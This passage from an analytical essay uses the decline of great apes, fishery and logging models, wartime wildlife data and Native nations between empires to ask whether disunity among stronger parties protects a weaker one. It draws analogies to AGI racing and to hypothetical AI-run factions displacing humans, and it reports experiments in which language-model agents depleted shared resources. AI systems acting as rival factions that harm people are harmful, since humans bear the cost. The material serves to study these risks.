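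The match between virus and illness at Virunga is good evidence that the virus made the gorillas sick, but it does not show who brought it. Köster and colleagues think people are a very likely source of the respiratory viruses, though they say firm proof of transmission from humans is generally lacking because researchers have seldom sampled apes and nearby people at the same time. In an earlier case at an American research institute, investigators traced one of the two viruses from sick captive chimpanzees back to the staff.

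The visits may do more good than harm. They discourage poachers, bring in money and allow vets to treat injured animals, and mountain gorillas have increased under intensive protection of this kind. Degrève and colleagues found that hunters at Nimba keep away from research camps, but chimpanzees do too. People's presence can endanger apes even if nobody wants the apes gone. A tourist with a cold, a guide who needs the work and a government that wants the revenue can start an outbreak that benefits none of them.

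### Organised action against apes

Humans did sometimes organise against apes. Early in the 20th century, French medical researchers set up a station at Kindia, in what is now Guinea, to supply chimpanzees for experiments. Laboratories elsewhere, including in the United States, also relied on animals taken from the wild. Collectors often shot mothers to get their infants. The institutes, dealers and colonial officials involved agreed to take apes and worked together to do it.

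This meets the definition of a bloc, but a small one. No reliable total exists for the captures, but a trade that supplied a limited number of laboratories probably explains at most a small part of the overall decline. The laboratories also needed a supply of living chimpanzees, so they had reason to want some left in the wild.

Employers have sometimes organised killings too. In 2012 an Indonesian court jailed four men over the killing of orangutans as pests at an oil-palm plantation in East Kalimantan. People within a single firm acted together in this case, but they did not need other plantations to join in.

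Colonial governments organised the use of land on a much larger scale. In 1899 France divided most of its Congo colony among about forty companies, giving them exclusive rights to products such as rubber and ivory. Africans suffered terribly under this policy. Its effect on apes is unknown, because nobody counted them at the time. Rubber collection sent people into the forest, but forced labour and disease may also have emptied some districts of people and left the apes there undisturbed. Walsh and colleagues connect resettlement policies in Gabon with later hunting, because the policies helped to concentrate wage-earning meat buyers in towns.

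State timber concessions come closest to a case of the stronger side acting as one. They cover 51% of the range that Strindberg and colleagues studied. If a government stopped granting them, legal logging in its forests would end, so in this respect one authority directs what many companies do. Governments also knew, at least in recent decades, that apes lived there. But each government decides only for its own territory, and it wants revenue and jobs, which don't require apes to disappear. Every country with wild apes has laws against killing or capturing them, so to the extent that governments agree about apes, they agree that people should leave them alone. The decline has continued because many people break these laws.

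The premise therefore needs narrower wording. Some groups of humans did act together against apes, and organised states and firms did much of the damage without targeting them. But most of the measured decline seems to come from hunting, forest clearing and disease, none of which required humans as a whole to act together.

### How far the displacement has gone

Köster and colleagues cite an estimate of about a million chimpanzees at the start of the 20th century, compared with 172,000 to 300,000 today. The older figure can only be a rough guess, because systematic nest surveys began much later. More recent estimates are better, though they cover different periods.

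| Apes | Estimated number | Measured change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western chimpanzees | 52,800 | Nest counts down 80%, 1990–2014 | Degrève and colleagues; Kühl and colleagues |
| Central chimpanzees | 128,760 | No significant change, 2005–2013 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Western lowland gorillas | 361,919 | Down 19.4%, 2005–2013 | Strindberg and colleagues |
| Bonobos | At least 15,000–20,000 | Uncertain | Köster and colleagues |
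| Sumatran orangutans | 11,694 | Down 19.5% since 2011 | Siregar |
| Tapanuli orangutans | 716 | First full survey, so no trend yet | Siregar |

Some of these numbers are higher than earlier ones because biologists searched more widely. Kühl and colleagues had estimated that there were about 35,000 western chimpanzees, and called this a minimum. A 1995 estimate put the number of gorillas in western equatorial Africa at 110,000. Strindberg and colleagues found more than three times as many, but also found that gorillas were still declining by about 2.7% a year.

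Records of where great apes live are also incomplete. *A new southern limit for the distribution of African great apes* reports the first systematic evidence of gorillas and chimpanzees in Angola's Mayombe National Park, which camera traps recorded only in 2023. Conservationists have kept some eastern gorilla populations stable, but Grauer's gorilla, which lives in the war-torn east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, has declined by roughly 60% in 20 years, according to Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026). An Ebola outbreak that began in the same region in May 2026 had infected at least 7,773 people by late September, but no known gorillas.

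Every great ape species survives and some populations are still large, so the displacement is only partial, though it is still under way. Most of the measured loss has happened in the past few decades, although humans and apes have lived on the same continents for far longer. Superior human intelligence was evidently not enough to cause a collapse on this scale until humans also had guns, roads, distant markets and a much larger population.

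We also can't tell from the surveys how the decline will end. Kühl and colleagues calculated that western chimpanzees would decline by 99% over three generations, or about 69 years, if the rate they measured continued. They extrapolated from sites mostly in one badly hit country, and much depends on what happens in Fouta Djallon, where the chimpanzees live on top of the world's largest bauxite deposits.

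## Why many separate users can do more harm than one

The loggers, hunters and farmers who displaced apes in Central Africa acted separately. If the apes would have done better with one company owning the whole forest, then the humans' lack of unity contributed to the harm. Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, mostly in fisheries. They often find that several users deplete a resource further than one owner would, even though this leaves the users poorer.

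### Open access

A resource is under open access when no one can exclude others from using it, as in a sea fishery without catch limits. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, argued that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation in fishing reflected the fact that the sea yielded no rent. Rent is the revenue left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. The owner of a good fishing ground could collect rent by keeping most boats out. If nobody owns the ground, the rent attracts more boats until the average boat just covers its costs.

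Each extra boat reduces what all the other boats catch, but its owner doesn't bear that loss. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* traces the later use of tradable fishing quotas to Gordon's argument, since a quota gives each fisher a share that others cannot take.

Separate users can overuse a shared resource even when entry is limited. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) describes an older result about a fixed group of herders on a village pasture, in which each herder earns less than if the group had cooperated. As the group grows, each herder keeps fewer cattle but the total rises, until the pasture yields no rent.

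### Clearing a forest

A simple model of logging shows how much the number of users matters. If x is the share of a forest still standing, the forest regrows by rx(1 − x) a year, where r sets the speed. Regrowth is slow both when the forest is nearly bare, because few trees are left to seed new ones, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room for more.

Now let n identical companies log this forest. One company chooses an effort e, say its number of crews, and fells qex a year, where q measures how productive a crew is. A crew therefore fells less as the forest thins. If E is the effort of all the companies together, the forest settles where felling equals regrowth:

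rx(1 − x) = qEx, so x = 1 − (q/r)E.

Each company sells its timber at a price p and pays c for each crew. Its yearly profit is

pqex − ce = pqe(x − m), where m = c/(pq).

Here m is the share of forest at which felling stops paying. Below it, a crew costs more than it brings in.

Suppose a company considers hiring one more crew. The new crew earns an amount proportional to x − m. It also thins the forest by q/r, so the crews the company already has fell less, which costs the company (q/r)e in the same units. The company stops hiring when the gain equals the loss:

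x − m = (q/r)e.

The other companies' crews also fell less, but the company leaves that out of its calculation. Because the companies are identical, each has 1/n of the crews, so (q/r)e = (1 − x)/n. Substituting this and solving for x gives

x = 1 − [n/(n + 1)](1 − m).

The table shows the outcome if felling stops paying once 10% of the forest is left.

| Companies | Forest left | Timber per year, compared with one owner | Combined profit, compared with one owner |
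|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 97% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 65% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 36% | 0% |

With unlimited entry, the companies employ twice as many crews as a single owner would and fell about a third as much timber.

If the apes in this forest need 20% of it to survive, they can barely coexist with eight companies, and nine or more will remove them. The companies don't need to know that the apes exist, and they may even hate each other. Hatred can make the outcome worse for the apes. If two companies each valued costing the other a dollar as highly as earning one, then by the same algebra they would clear the forest down to 10%, the same level that unlimited entry would leave.

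The single owner leaves 55% of the forest standing because those trees will earn it money later, and the apes benefit only by accident. If the apes needed 60%, a single owner would displace them too.

Rivalry can also help outsiders. The fraction n/(n + 1) appears in the French mathematician Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competing sellers, in which more sellers produce more goods at lower prices. So rivalry tends to help outsiders who want what the rivals produce and hurt those who depend on what the rivals use up. Rivalry among automated firms could do both to people, who could buy the firms' services while competing with them for land and electricity.

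### Costs and restraint

The forest result depends heavily on the cost of clearing. If felling stopped being profitable once only 30% of the forest was left, the apes would be safe no matter how many companies were felling. Roads, chainsaws and higher timber prices all lower that threshold.

Dasgupta and colleagues find an even sharper divide in a model with a vast number of tiny harvesters, each taking only as much as is worth the effort. If their total harvest is less than the most the resource can replace each year, the resource survives without any rules, and a planner acting for the whole group would choose the same harvest. If the total is more, they destroy the resource in a finite time, although they would all be better off preserving it. The number of harvesters a resource can withstand rises with its rate of regrowth, its size and the cost of harvesting.

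A fall in harvesting costs can therefore ruin a resource that people had used safely for centuries, even if no one becomes greedier. This fits the timing of the apes' decline, though population growth and Ebola also played a part.

Some users may hold back while others don't. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a responsible population, whose policies would sustain a shared resource if it were the only user, and several "greedy" ones. The leader of each greedy population earns its rate of extraction times the level of the resource, much like the logging companies. The resource falls as the number of greedy populations grows, but some of the responsible population's policies keep it from ever running out.

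The same game also has outcomes in which the resource is gone and no leader has a reason to change course. This happens when, no matter which greedy population stops, the others together still extract more than the responsible one can restore. A country or firm that gave up its share alone would lose income without saving the resource.

### When a single owner is no safer

The forest model understates the harm a single owner can do, because it gives profit in a hundred years the same weight as profit today. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that an owner who discounts the future may profit most by harvesting a species to extinction. This can happen if the species grows slowly relative to the discount rate (the return the owner could earn elsewhere) and if even the last animals are worth more than they cost to catch.

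Suppose a stand of hardwood is worth $1 million and grows by 2% a year. An owner who fells only the new growth earns $20,000 a year forever, while one who fells everything and invests the money at 6% earns $60,000 a year. Being the only owner does not make the first choice more attractive. The second becomes less attractive if the last trees are hard to reach, because the owner would then get less than $1 million for the stand.

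Even a patient sole owner may wipe out a species. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers a species that cannot recover once it falls below some minimum number. If the stock starts small enough, the owner profits most by harvesting it to extinction, whatever the discount rate.

A single owner also won't protect a forest if the land is worth more without it. The logging companies in the model earn money only from trees, so each has some reason to keep trees standing, but a palm-oil company wants the land. If plantations pay better than timber everywhere, one owner will clear the whole forest, and so will a hundred owners with a plot each. Many orangutans lost their habitat this way, and the number of companies may have made little difference to them.

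Rivals might also clear less than a single owner if they destroyed one another's equipment. Suppose ten companies burn each other's trucks so often that the cost of felling doubles, and felling stops being profitable when 20% of the forest remains instead of 10%. They would then leave 27% standing instead of 18%, and the apes would survive. Hostility can therefore increase or reduce clearing, depending on whether the companies hurt one another by taking trees or by making trees harder to take.

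### Several competitors, none of them sufficient

Ecologists have a related idea called diffuse competition, in which several competitors together exclude a species that none of them would exclude alone. It doesn't involve owners or profits. The American ecologist Robert MacArthur used the term in 1972.

Suppose a habitat could support 100 animals of a weaker species if no competitors lived there. Each animal of a stronger species uses 0.8 times as much of what the weaker species needs as a weaker animal does. In a standard model of competition, the weaker species can grow from small numbers only if all its competitors together use less than 100 of its own animals would.

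Suppose a habitat has 100 places for a weaker species. A stronger species with 100 members takes up 80 of them, so the weaker one survives in the remaining 20. Now add a second, equally strong species, and suppose each member of either stronger species takes up half a place for the other. The two limit each other to about 67 members each, fewer than either would have alone. But together they take up about 107 places, more than the 100 available, so the weaker species disappears.

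The result changes if the two stronger species compete with each other as intensely as they compete with the weaker one. At 0.8 in both directions, they limit each other to about 56 members each and take up 89 places, so the weaker species survives. Competition between the stronger species can therefore protect the weaker one, but it has to be intense. In this model, adding more competitors eventually excludes the weaker species whenever they compete with it more intensely than with one another.

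It also becomes hard to blame any one competitor. With ten stronger species and the original numbers, removing one reduces the places taken up from 145 to 144, so a study of that species would find that it did almost no harm. Something similar may apply to the hunters, farmers and logging crews who displaced apes.

The model leaves out the ways in which competitors can make one another's work easier, as the loggers' roads did for hunters.

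### Racing to build AI

AI developers can make the whole world less safe as each tries to get ahead of its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe called doom in the model. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

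If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. Total speed rises, and so does the risk that AGI brings doom when it arrives. One intuition is that a firm's safety work matters only if that firm wins the race, which is less likely when it has more rivals. The firms resemble the logging companies because each would prefer a slower race but bears only part of the harm from a faster one.

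The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from AGI. With more firms than that, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

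Suppose ten equal firms race for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of doom, which would cost each firm 50 and make the prize worthless. A firm that races has a 10% chance of winning and a 70% chance of avoiding doom, so it expects to gain 7 and lose 15, a net loss of 8. If it stays out while the others race and the risk is unchanged, it expects to lose 15. Each firm therefore races, although all of them would be better off if none did.

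In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are fewer than the critical number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, but in a more crowded market they raise the risk of doom. The model therefore doesn't support limiting AI firms' computing power in every case.

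In *The Suicide Region*, Tan reaches a related conclusion about the United States and China. Under standard investment theory, an investor should wait when an outcome is very uncertain, because waiting lets them avoid a bad project. Waiting is much less valuable in an AGI race, since a country that stays out still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

These models identify an incentive but don't measure how strong it is. The first result assumes the industry's total resources are fixed, but real firms often bring new money with them. Some work, such as making a system follow instructions reliably, may also improve both safety and sales. The loggers who overcut the apes' forest lost only some profit, but the competitors in these models would suffer the catastrophe themselves, which gives them a stronger reason to agree on limits.

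### Language models sharing a resource

Researchers have begun to put groups of AI agents in charge of shared fisheries, pastures and energy stores. An early example was GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Researchers have since run experiments to find out when such groups fail.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, all copies of the same model, a shared energy reserve that refilled by the same kind of rule as the forest. The prompt told each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to preserve the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

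The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours from the reserve each round. The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled, and ran each setting ten times with each of three small models, from OpenAI, Google and xAI. When the reserve could replace up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models kept it healthy for the full 24 rounds. When it could replace at most 9.17, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and nearly all the shortages came in the second half of the run.

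The agents could have avoided this by cutting some of their flexible demand. The researchers calculated that a planner acting for the group would have preserved the reserve, and so would four selfish users who cared enough about later rounds. The agents' choices looked more like those of selfish users who value each round about 8 to 10% less than the one before. So selfishness alone does not explain the result. The agents may have planned poorly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Google's model but did not help the other two.

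Fisheries show a similar pattern. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents who could talk to one another share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Rehm tested eight models, running each five times per setting. When the lake could supply more than the agents needed, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent still active in 72.5% of runs. That fell to 20% both when the agents had to save fish early to get through later shortages and when the lake could not feed all five. Letting the agents pass binding laws raised the three figures to 85%, 22.5% and 25%, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

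The number of users matters too, at least once they copy success. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, told three models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for a 20-round game about a shared resource. In their simulation, 512 users each picked a model and an attitude, played in groups, and tended to copy users who had earned more. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), users in groups of 4 ended up at 91%, and users in groups of 64 at 15%. This is probably because some groups of 4 contain only public-spirited strategies and do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 nearly always includes some selfish strategies, which earn more than the others in the group.

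Some groups of equals can sustain a shared resource. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four agents a $120 pool that doubled after each round but could not exceed $120. For five of the six models in the main results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in all five runs. For the sixth, OpenAI's o4-mini, it lasted that long in 40% of runs.

The payoffs help explain why these groups did so well. Taking another $3 from the pool earned an agent 1 point but immediately lost it 0.75 points, because the agents shared the value of whatever remained. An agent therefore gained only 0.25 points by overusing the pool. In the forest, by comparison, each of ten companies bears only a tenth of the damage it does.

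Borah also tested a version in which one of the four agents was a "king" that moved last and could take everything left. Survival fell by 76.7% on average. GPT-5 went from preserving the pool in every run to losing it in every run, although GPT-4o still always preserved it. A king differs from the single owner in the forest model because the other three also draw on the pool and the king can't stop them. But the result suggests that one dominant user among many can be worse for a resource than several equal ones.

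*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game where they harvested apples that grew back more slowly as they became scarce. The language-model groups had generally used up the apples within 250 steps. Human groups usually left some, and in a harder version kept going for 1,000 steps. But small groups of people in a game are a poor guide to how millions of strangers along logging roads would behave.

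Telling agents to be kind may not be enough either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups of agents told to be altruistic, groups told to be selfish, and mixed groups. Each simulation was stopped at 50 rounds, partly because most groups in early tests had exhausted the resource by about then.

Many similar users can also leave a resource underused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave agents a choice between two computer servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine agents each had a last chance to complete a job, and the recovered server could take six jobs while the other could take two. The agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, were shown that the recovered server was working again.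 In all 24 runs where they also had full information about how it could recover, all nine chose it, so three jobs failed while the other server sat idle.

Servers don't wear out as forests do, so we can learn little about depletion from this experiment. But it does reveal an assumption in the forest model, which treats the forest as a single stock that all the companies deplete evenly. If AI systems with similar training all went after the same few sites, they might exhaust those and overlook others, where a weaker side could survive.

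Most of these experiments used small, cheap models in groups of four or five, and they varied a lot in what the agents knew and could say to one another. None included anyone in the position of the apes. The agents who emptied the reserve or the lake went short themselves afterwards, which gave them a reason to stop. Loggers never had such a reason to spare gorillas.

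## Whether fighting among the strong protects the weak

In the logging model, ten companies that burned one another's trucks left more forest standing than ten that only competed for trees. The most serious reason to think that disunity helps a weaker side is that the strong can't use trucks, soldiers or money against it that they have used up fighting one another. War might also keep rivals out of land they both claim, exhaust them, or lead each of them to seek the weaker side as an ally.

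Wild animals can't bargain, so what happens to them in wartime is evidence only of how much the weak gain from empty land and exhausted rivals. Evidence about whether the weak gain from alliances has to come from human history.

### Game between warring nations

The American explorers Meriwether Lewis and William Clark crossed the continent and back between 1804 and 1806, living largely on animals that their party shot. In 1999, Paul Martin and Christine Szuter used the party's records to argue that war had protected game. Several Native nations disputed the land along the upper Missouri, in what is now Montana, so nobody could safely hunt there all year. Farther west, toward the Columbia River, people hunted without a break. Martin and Szuter called the disputed land a war zone and the land to the west a game sink. *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United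 States* (Lyman and Wolverton, 2002) reprints Martin and Szuter's tally of the animals the party killed.

| Part of the journey | Label | Large animals killed | Days | Kills per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Missouri, April–July 1805 | War zone | 193 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Columbia, September–November 1805 | Game sink | 28 | 50 | 0.56 |
| Columbia, March–May 1806 | Game sink | 61 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Yellowstone and upper Missouri, June–August 1806 | War zone | 318 | 50 | 6.4 |

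Over both years the party killed more than four times as many large animals a day in the war zone. Oregon State University's *Lewis and Clark notes reveal history, human impacts* quotes Clark's remark from August 1806 that wild animals were most numerous "in the country between the nations which are at war with each other". In the Columbia Basin, the party had to eat 195 dogs and some of its horses.

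Lyman and Wolverton doubt that hunting explains as much of this as Martin and Szuter thought. They counted the kills in the journals again and found no sharp border between the two areas. Even in the middle of the supposed war zone, Lewis complained on two successive days in May 1805 that game was getting scarce. The tallies also depend on how hard the party was hunting. At one camp it killed 30 animals in three days because it was stocking up for a stretch where it expected little food. Archaeological remains suggest bison were abundant in eastern Washington only during a cooler, wetter period, so there might have been few of them in 1805 even without hunters.

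Researchers at Oregon State also found more animals between nations in conflict, but they worked from the same journals, so their finding is not independent support. Contested land probably did shelter some game, though nobody can tell from these records how much. The shelter didn't outlast the conflict. Once the United States controlled the plains, commercial hunters cut the bison from many millions to about a thousand by the late 1880s.

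### Land that armies leave alone

The Korean Demilitarized Zone is a clearer case. White-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and other threatened animals live in this strip, about 4 km wide, between the armies of North and South Korea. The armistice of 1953 emptied the strip by requiring both armies to pull back, and both have mostly stayed out since. The animals have this refuge because the two enemies cooperate on this one point.

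In *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, the ecologists Daskin and Pringle describe several other exceptions to the harm war usually does. Elephants multiplied during Zimbabwe's war in the 1970s, allegedly because the bush was too dangerous even for ivory poachers. In Colombia, militias required people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing because it hid fighters, weapons and coca. After the peace accord, fires inside protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018.

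Colombia is a poor example of rivalry protecting forest, though. An armed group controlled the forest and wanted it standing, so it was more like the single owner in the logging model. Elsewhere in the country, people cleared a lot of land for cattle, coca and mines during the war.

In all these cases, armed people either stayed out of the land or kept others out. But many wars drive soldiers, refugees and miners into places where few people went before.

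### African wildlife in wartime

In 2018 Daskin and Pringle tested which effect is more common. They gathered 253 estimates of how fast populations grew or shrank, covering 36 species of large plant-eating mammals in 126 African protected areas between 1946 and 2010. They compared these trends with how often armed conflict occurred in each area, and with other possible influences such as body size, drought, mineral deposits and the quality of government.

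Conflict frequency predicted population trends better than any other factor studied. Populations were stable in peacetime, but one year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to make them shrink. Where conflict was frequent, nearly all populations declined. Few populations disappeared entirely.

This is a correlation, and wars might tend to break out where wildlife would have declined anyway. But none of the measures of governance and development had a significant effect, so bad government alone probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that biologists, many of them kept away by war, have few reliable counts from the Congo Basin and much of West Africa, where most African apes live. Daskin and Pringle also wonder whether the happy exceptions are really rare or scholars and journalists just report them less.

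An analysis that Daskin and Pringle cite found that tropical forest also disappeared two to four times as fast in areas with conflict between 1992 and 2015. The analysis didn't account for differences in population density or in how easily people could reach the forest.

Because most populations survive, many can recover. Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost over 90% of its large herbivores in the civil war of 1977–92, and its elephants, hippos, buffalo and antelope have since rebounded under a well-funded conservation programme. But several of the park's top predator species vanished, partly because they lost their prey and partly because hunters' snares caught them by accident.

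### Grauer's gorilla in the Congo wars

Grauer's gorilla lives only in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, hundreds of thousands of refugees crossed into the region, and a war followed from 1996 to 2003. Dozens of armed groups formed, and many fought over mines. According to *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016), this harmed gorillas because miners and fighters lived in remote forest and hunted for food. They preferred large animals, and one gorilla provides a lot of meat for a single cartridge. Gorillas are also easy to track because they move in groups on the ground.

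Surveys in 1994–95 put the gorilla population at 16,900. Plumptre and his co-authors later estimated that gorillas still occupied about 19,700 square kilometres, at an average density of 0.193 per square kilometre. That gives a population of 3,800 (95% interval 1,280 to 9,050), a fall of 77%. At six of the ten sites with repeated counts, teams found 82 to 100% fewer nests per kilometre than before.

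The true fall was probably smaller. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, raised the estimate to 6,800, which would be a fall of about 60%, after teams surveyed the Oku forests, which they had largely been unable to reach because of insecurity. Plumptre explained in Salon's *An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists* (2021) that, despite the higher estimate, gorilla numbers had held steady in Oku and declined in neighboring Kahuzi-Biega National Park, where rebels had been present for 20 to 25 years.

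Rebels can't be the whole explanation, because armed groups operated around Oku too. Plumptre and colleagues found that gorillas were scarcer near mines, roads and villages, which suggests that where people settled and hunted mattered a lot. Chimpanzee numbers were stable overall through the same war in the same forests. Chimpanzees tend to slip away silently when hunters approach, while a male gorilla turns to face them and gets shot.

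The gorillas might have declined without a war. In the core of their range, the area they occupied had already shrunk from 15,870 square kilometres in 1959 to 12,770 in 1994. But the yearly loss then roughly doubled, and by the 2010s the area was down to 9,005. Some people blamed the Batwa, an indigenous group the state had evicted from Kahuzi-Biega National Park. Mongabay's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, biggest factor in decline of Grauer's gorillas* (2024) describes a study that compared gorilla counts in the park's highlands with the date of the eviction and other events. The researchers concluded that the numbers changed regardless of whether the Batwa were there.

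The highland gorillas also provide the best evidence of what could have helped. About half of them died in the 1990s, when insecurity disrupted patrols. After 2000, the park concentrated its guards in the highlands and revived gorilla tourism. Although the region remained dangerous throughout the recovery, by 2014 teams were finding 47% more nests per kilometre.

Even if the fighting ended tomorrow, the species would need about 25 years to recover from 6,800 to 16,900, assuming it grew at 3.7% a year, the optimistic rate that Ryan and Walsh used for gorillas.

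### One occupier or two

The latest war in the region allows a rough comparison between a park that one armed group holds and a park that several fight over. M23, a Rwanda-backed rebel group, took most of the southern sector of Virunga National Park in late 2022. In early 2025 it advanced on Kahuzi-Biega, where parts of the highlands have since changed hands repeatedly between M23 and pro-government militias.

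In Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Armed Conflict Menaces Gorilla Habitat in Eastern DRC*, Lara Collart and Fergus O'Leary Simpson compare Virunga and Kahuzi-Biega. In Virunga, M23 banned charcoal production, the main reason people cut trees there. It did so partly because it wanted to look like a competent government, and partly because Rwanda earns a lot from tourists who visit mountain gorillas, which move freely across the border. In Kahuzi-Biega, both sides taxed the charcoal trade. M23 took the guards' weapons, and so much charcoal came out of the park in the first half of 2025 that prices in the nearest city fell by up to half. Since no one could say which side had destroyed a given patch of forest, neither had much of a reputation to protect.

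This fits the theory of open access quite well, because a group has some reason to preserve a forest if it expects to keep it, but not if it may lose it next month. But the comparison has serious limits. Virunga is more famous, and its gorillas are worth more to Rwanda. M23 also took part in the illegal timber trade. People who fled its advance cut firewood in Virunga, where the southern sector lost 1,222 hectares of tree cover in 2023, about twice the yearly average for 2019–22.

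The ban also moved some of the damage to Kahuzi-Biega's highlands. Charcoal traders who could no longer use Virunga went there instead, and tree loss rose from 131 hectares in 2022 to 1,171 in 2023, well before M23 arrived.

The mountain gorilla population is not known to have collapsed during the war so far. Virunga National Park registered at least eight gorilla births in 2025, according to Africanews (2026). But guards can't patrol the areas that M23 occupies, so deaths there could easily go unnoticed.

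### Whether exhausted rivals do less harm

Gorillas declined during the Congo wars even though the wars led to an estimated five million human deaths. Daskin and Pringle also found that the number of people a conflict killed had no significant effect on what happened to animals there. If animals benefited whenever humans killed one another, they should have done best in the deadliest wars.

A likely reason is that war damages the protection of animals more than it damages the ability to kill them. Protecting a park takes salaries, vehicles, courts and a working government, while killing a gorilla takes only a rifle, and wars make rifles easy to get. More than 150 rangers in eastern Congo have died on the job since 1980.

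Exhaustion from fighting should protect the weak more when harming them takes substantial resources and organisation. El Salvador's civil war reportedly slowed farming and forest clearing in the 1980s because it depressed the economy. By the same reasoning, a war would do more to stop the construction of a hydropower dam than to stop a man from setting a snare. AI-run factions that could harm people only by building vast new industries would likewise be easier to exhaust than factions that could do it with few resources.

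Rivalry can strengthen rivals instead of exhausting them. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that centuries of war forced European rulers to build tax systems, bureaucracies and standing armies. If he was right, fighting one another made European states more dangerous to everyone else, including the weaker peoples they later met overseas.

Fighters may also harm the weak to hurt an enemy. In Virunga, park guards interfered with the trade of charcoal producers under militia control. The producers killed mountain gorillas to undermine the park, and had reason to do so only because some humans wanted to protect the gorillas.

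### Native nations between France and Britain

People, unlike gorillas, can offer help in exchange for something they want. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the European balance of power. That warning was right for the Native nations around the Great Lakes in 1815, but it would have been wrong in 1715.

*The Middle Ground* (1991), by the historian Richard White, describes how France claimed the region but had far too few soldiers to rule it. France needed Native hunters for furs and, above all, Native warriors against the British and the Iroquois. French governors therefore gave presents every year and mediated quarrels between Native nations. When a Native man killed a Frenchman, they often had to accept compensation, as Native custom allowed, instead of executing him. Nations that disliked French terms could threaten to trade with the British.

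The rivalry between European powers didn't protect a nation that France had no need for. The Meskwaki, who lived west of Lake Michigan, fought several of France's Native allies. In 1730 the French and those allies trapped a large group of Meskwaki and killed hundreds of them. The nations that France did need had to fight in its wars in return for protection.

Britain conquered Canada in 1760, and three years later France gave up its claims in the region. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut the presents Britain gave to Native nations and restricted sales of gunpowder to them, since he no longer had to compete with France for their support. Many of these nations rose against him in 1763 and captured most of the British forts around the Great Lakes. Britain then resumed giving presents and tried to keep colonists east of the Appalachians. The nations could still win concessions without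 a second empire to turn to, but only by fighting.

After American independence, Britain and the United States became rivals, and the British in Canada again supplied Native nations with arms. The support was unreliable. In 1794 British soldiers shut the gates of their fort against Native warriors retreating from an American army. In 1814, at the talks that ended the War of 1812, Britain dropped its demand for a separate Native territory. After that, no empire seriously competed for these nations' support, and in 1830 Congress authorised the president to move Native peoples west of the Mississippi.

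Rivalry among stronger powers had protected many of the Great Lakes nations for over a century. But that protection depended on decisions made in London, Paris and Washington, and a single treaty could end it.

### States caught between rivals

Most of this history concerns one region, so we can't infer from it how weak parties between rivals usually fare. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, examined the question for states in general. She compared buffer states, which she defines as states that lie between two rivals, with other states, allowing for each state's power and alliances and for changes after the Second World War. She used event history analysis, which estimates a state's risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then, and how that risk varies with its circumstances.

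Buffer states were significantly more likely to die. How powerful a state was, by contrast, had only a tenuous connection with its survival.

Fazal's explanation is that neither rival can trust the other to leave the buffer alone. Suppose a rival loses 1 if it conquers the buffer, 5 if the other rival conquers it, and nothing if the buffer stays independent. Both rivals prefer it independent, but a rival that sees more than a 20% chance of the other attacking does better to attack first. Russia, Prussia and Austria took all of Poland in three rounds between 1772 and 1795, each unwilling to let the others gain alone.

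*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) found strong support for Fazal's claim in a wider set of cases, which includes groups that hold territory without recognition as states. It found no support for the alternative explanation that territorial disputes both make states into buffers and get them conquered, in which case lying between rivals would do no harm in itself. Buffers also lost more of their wars.

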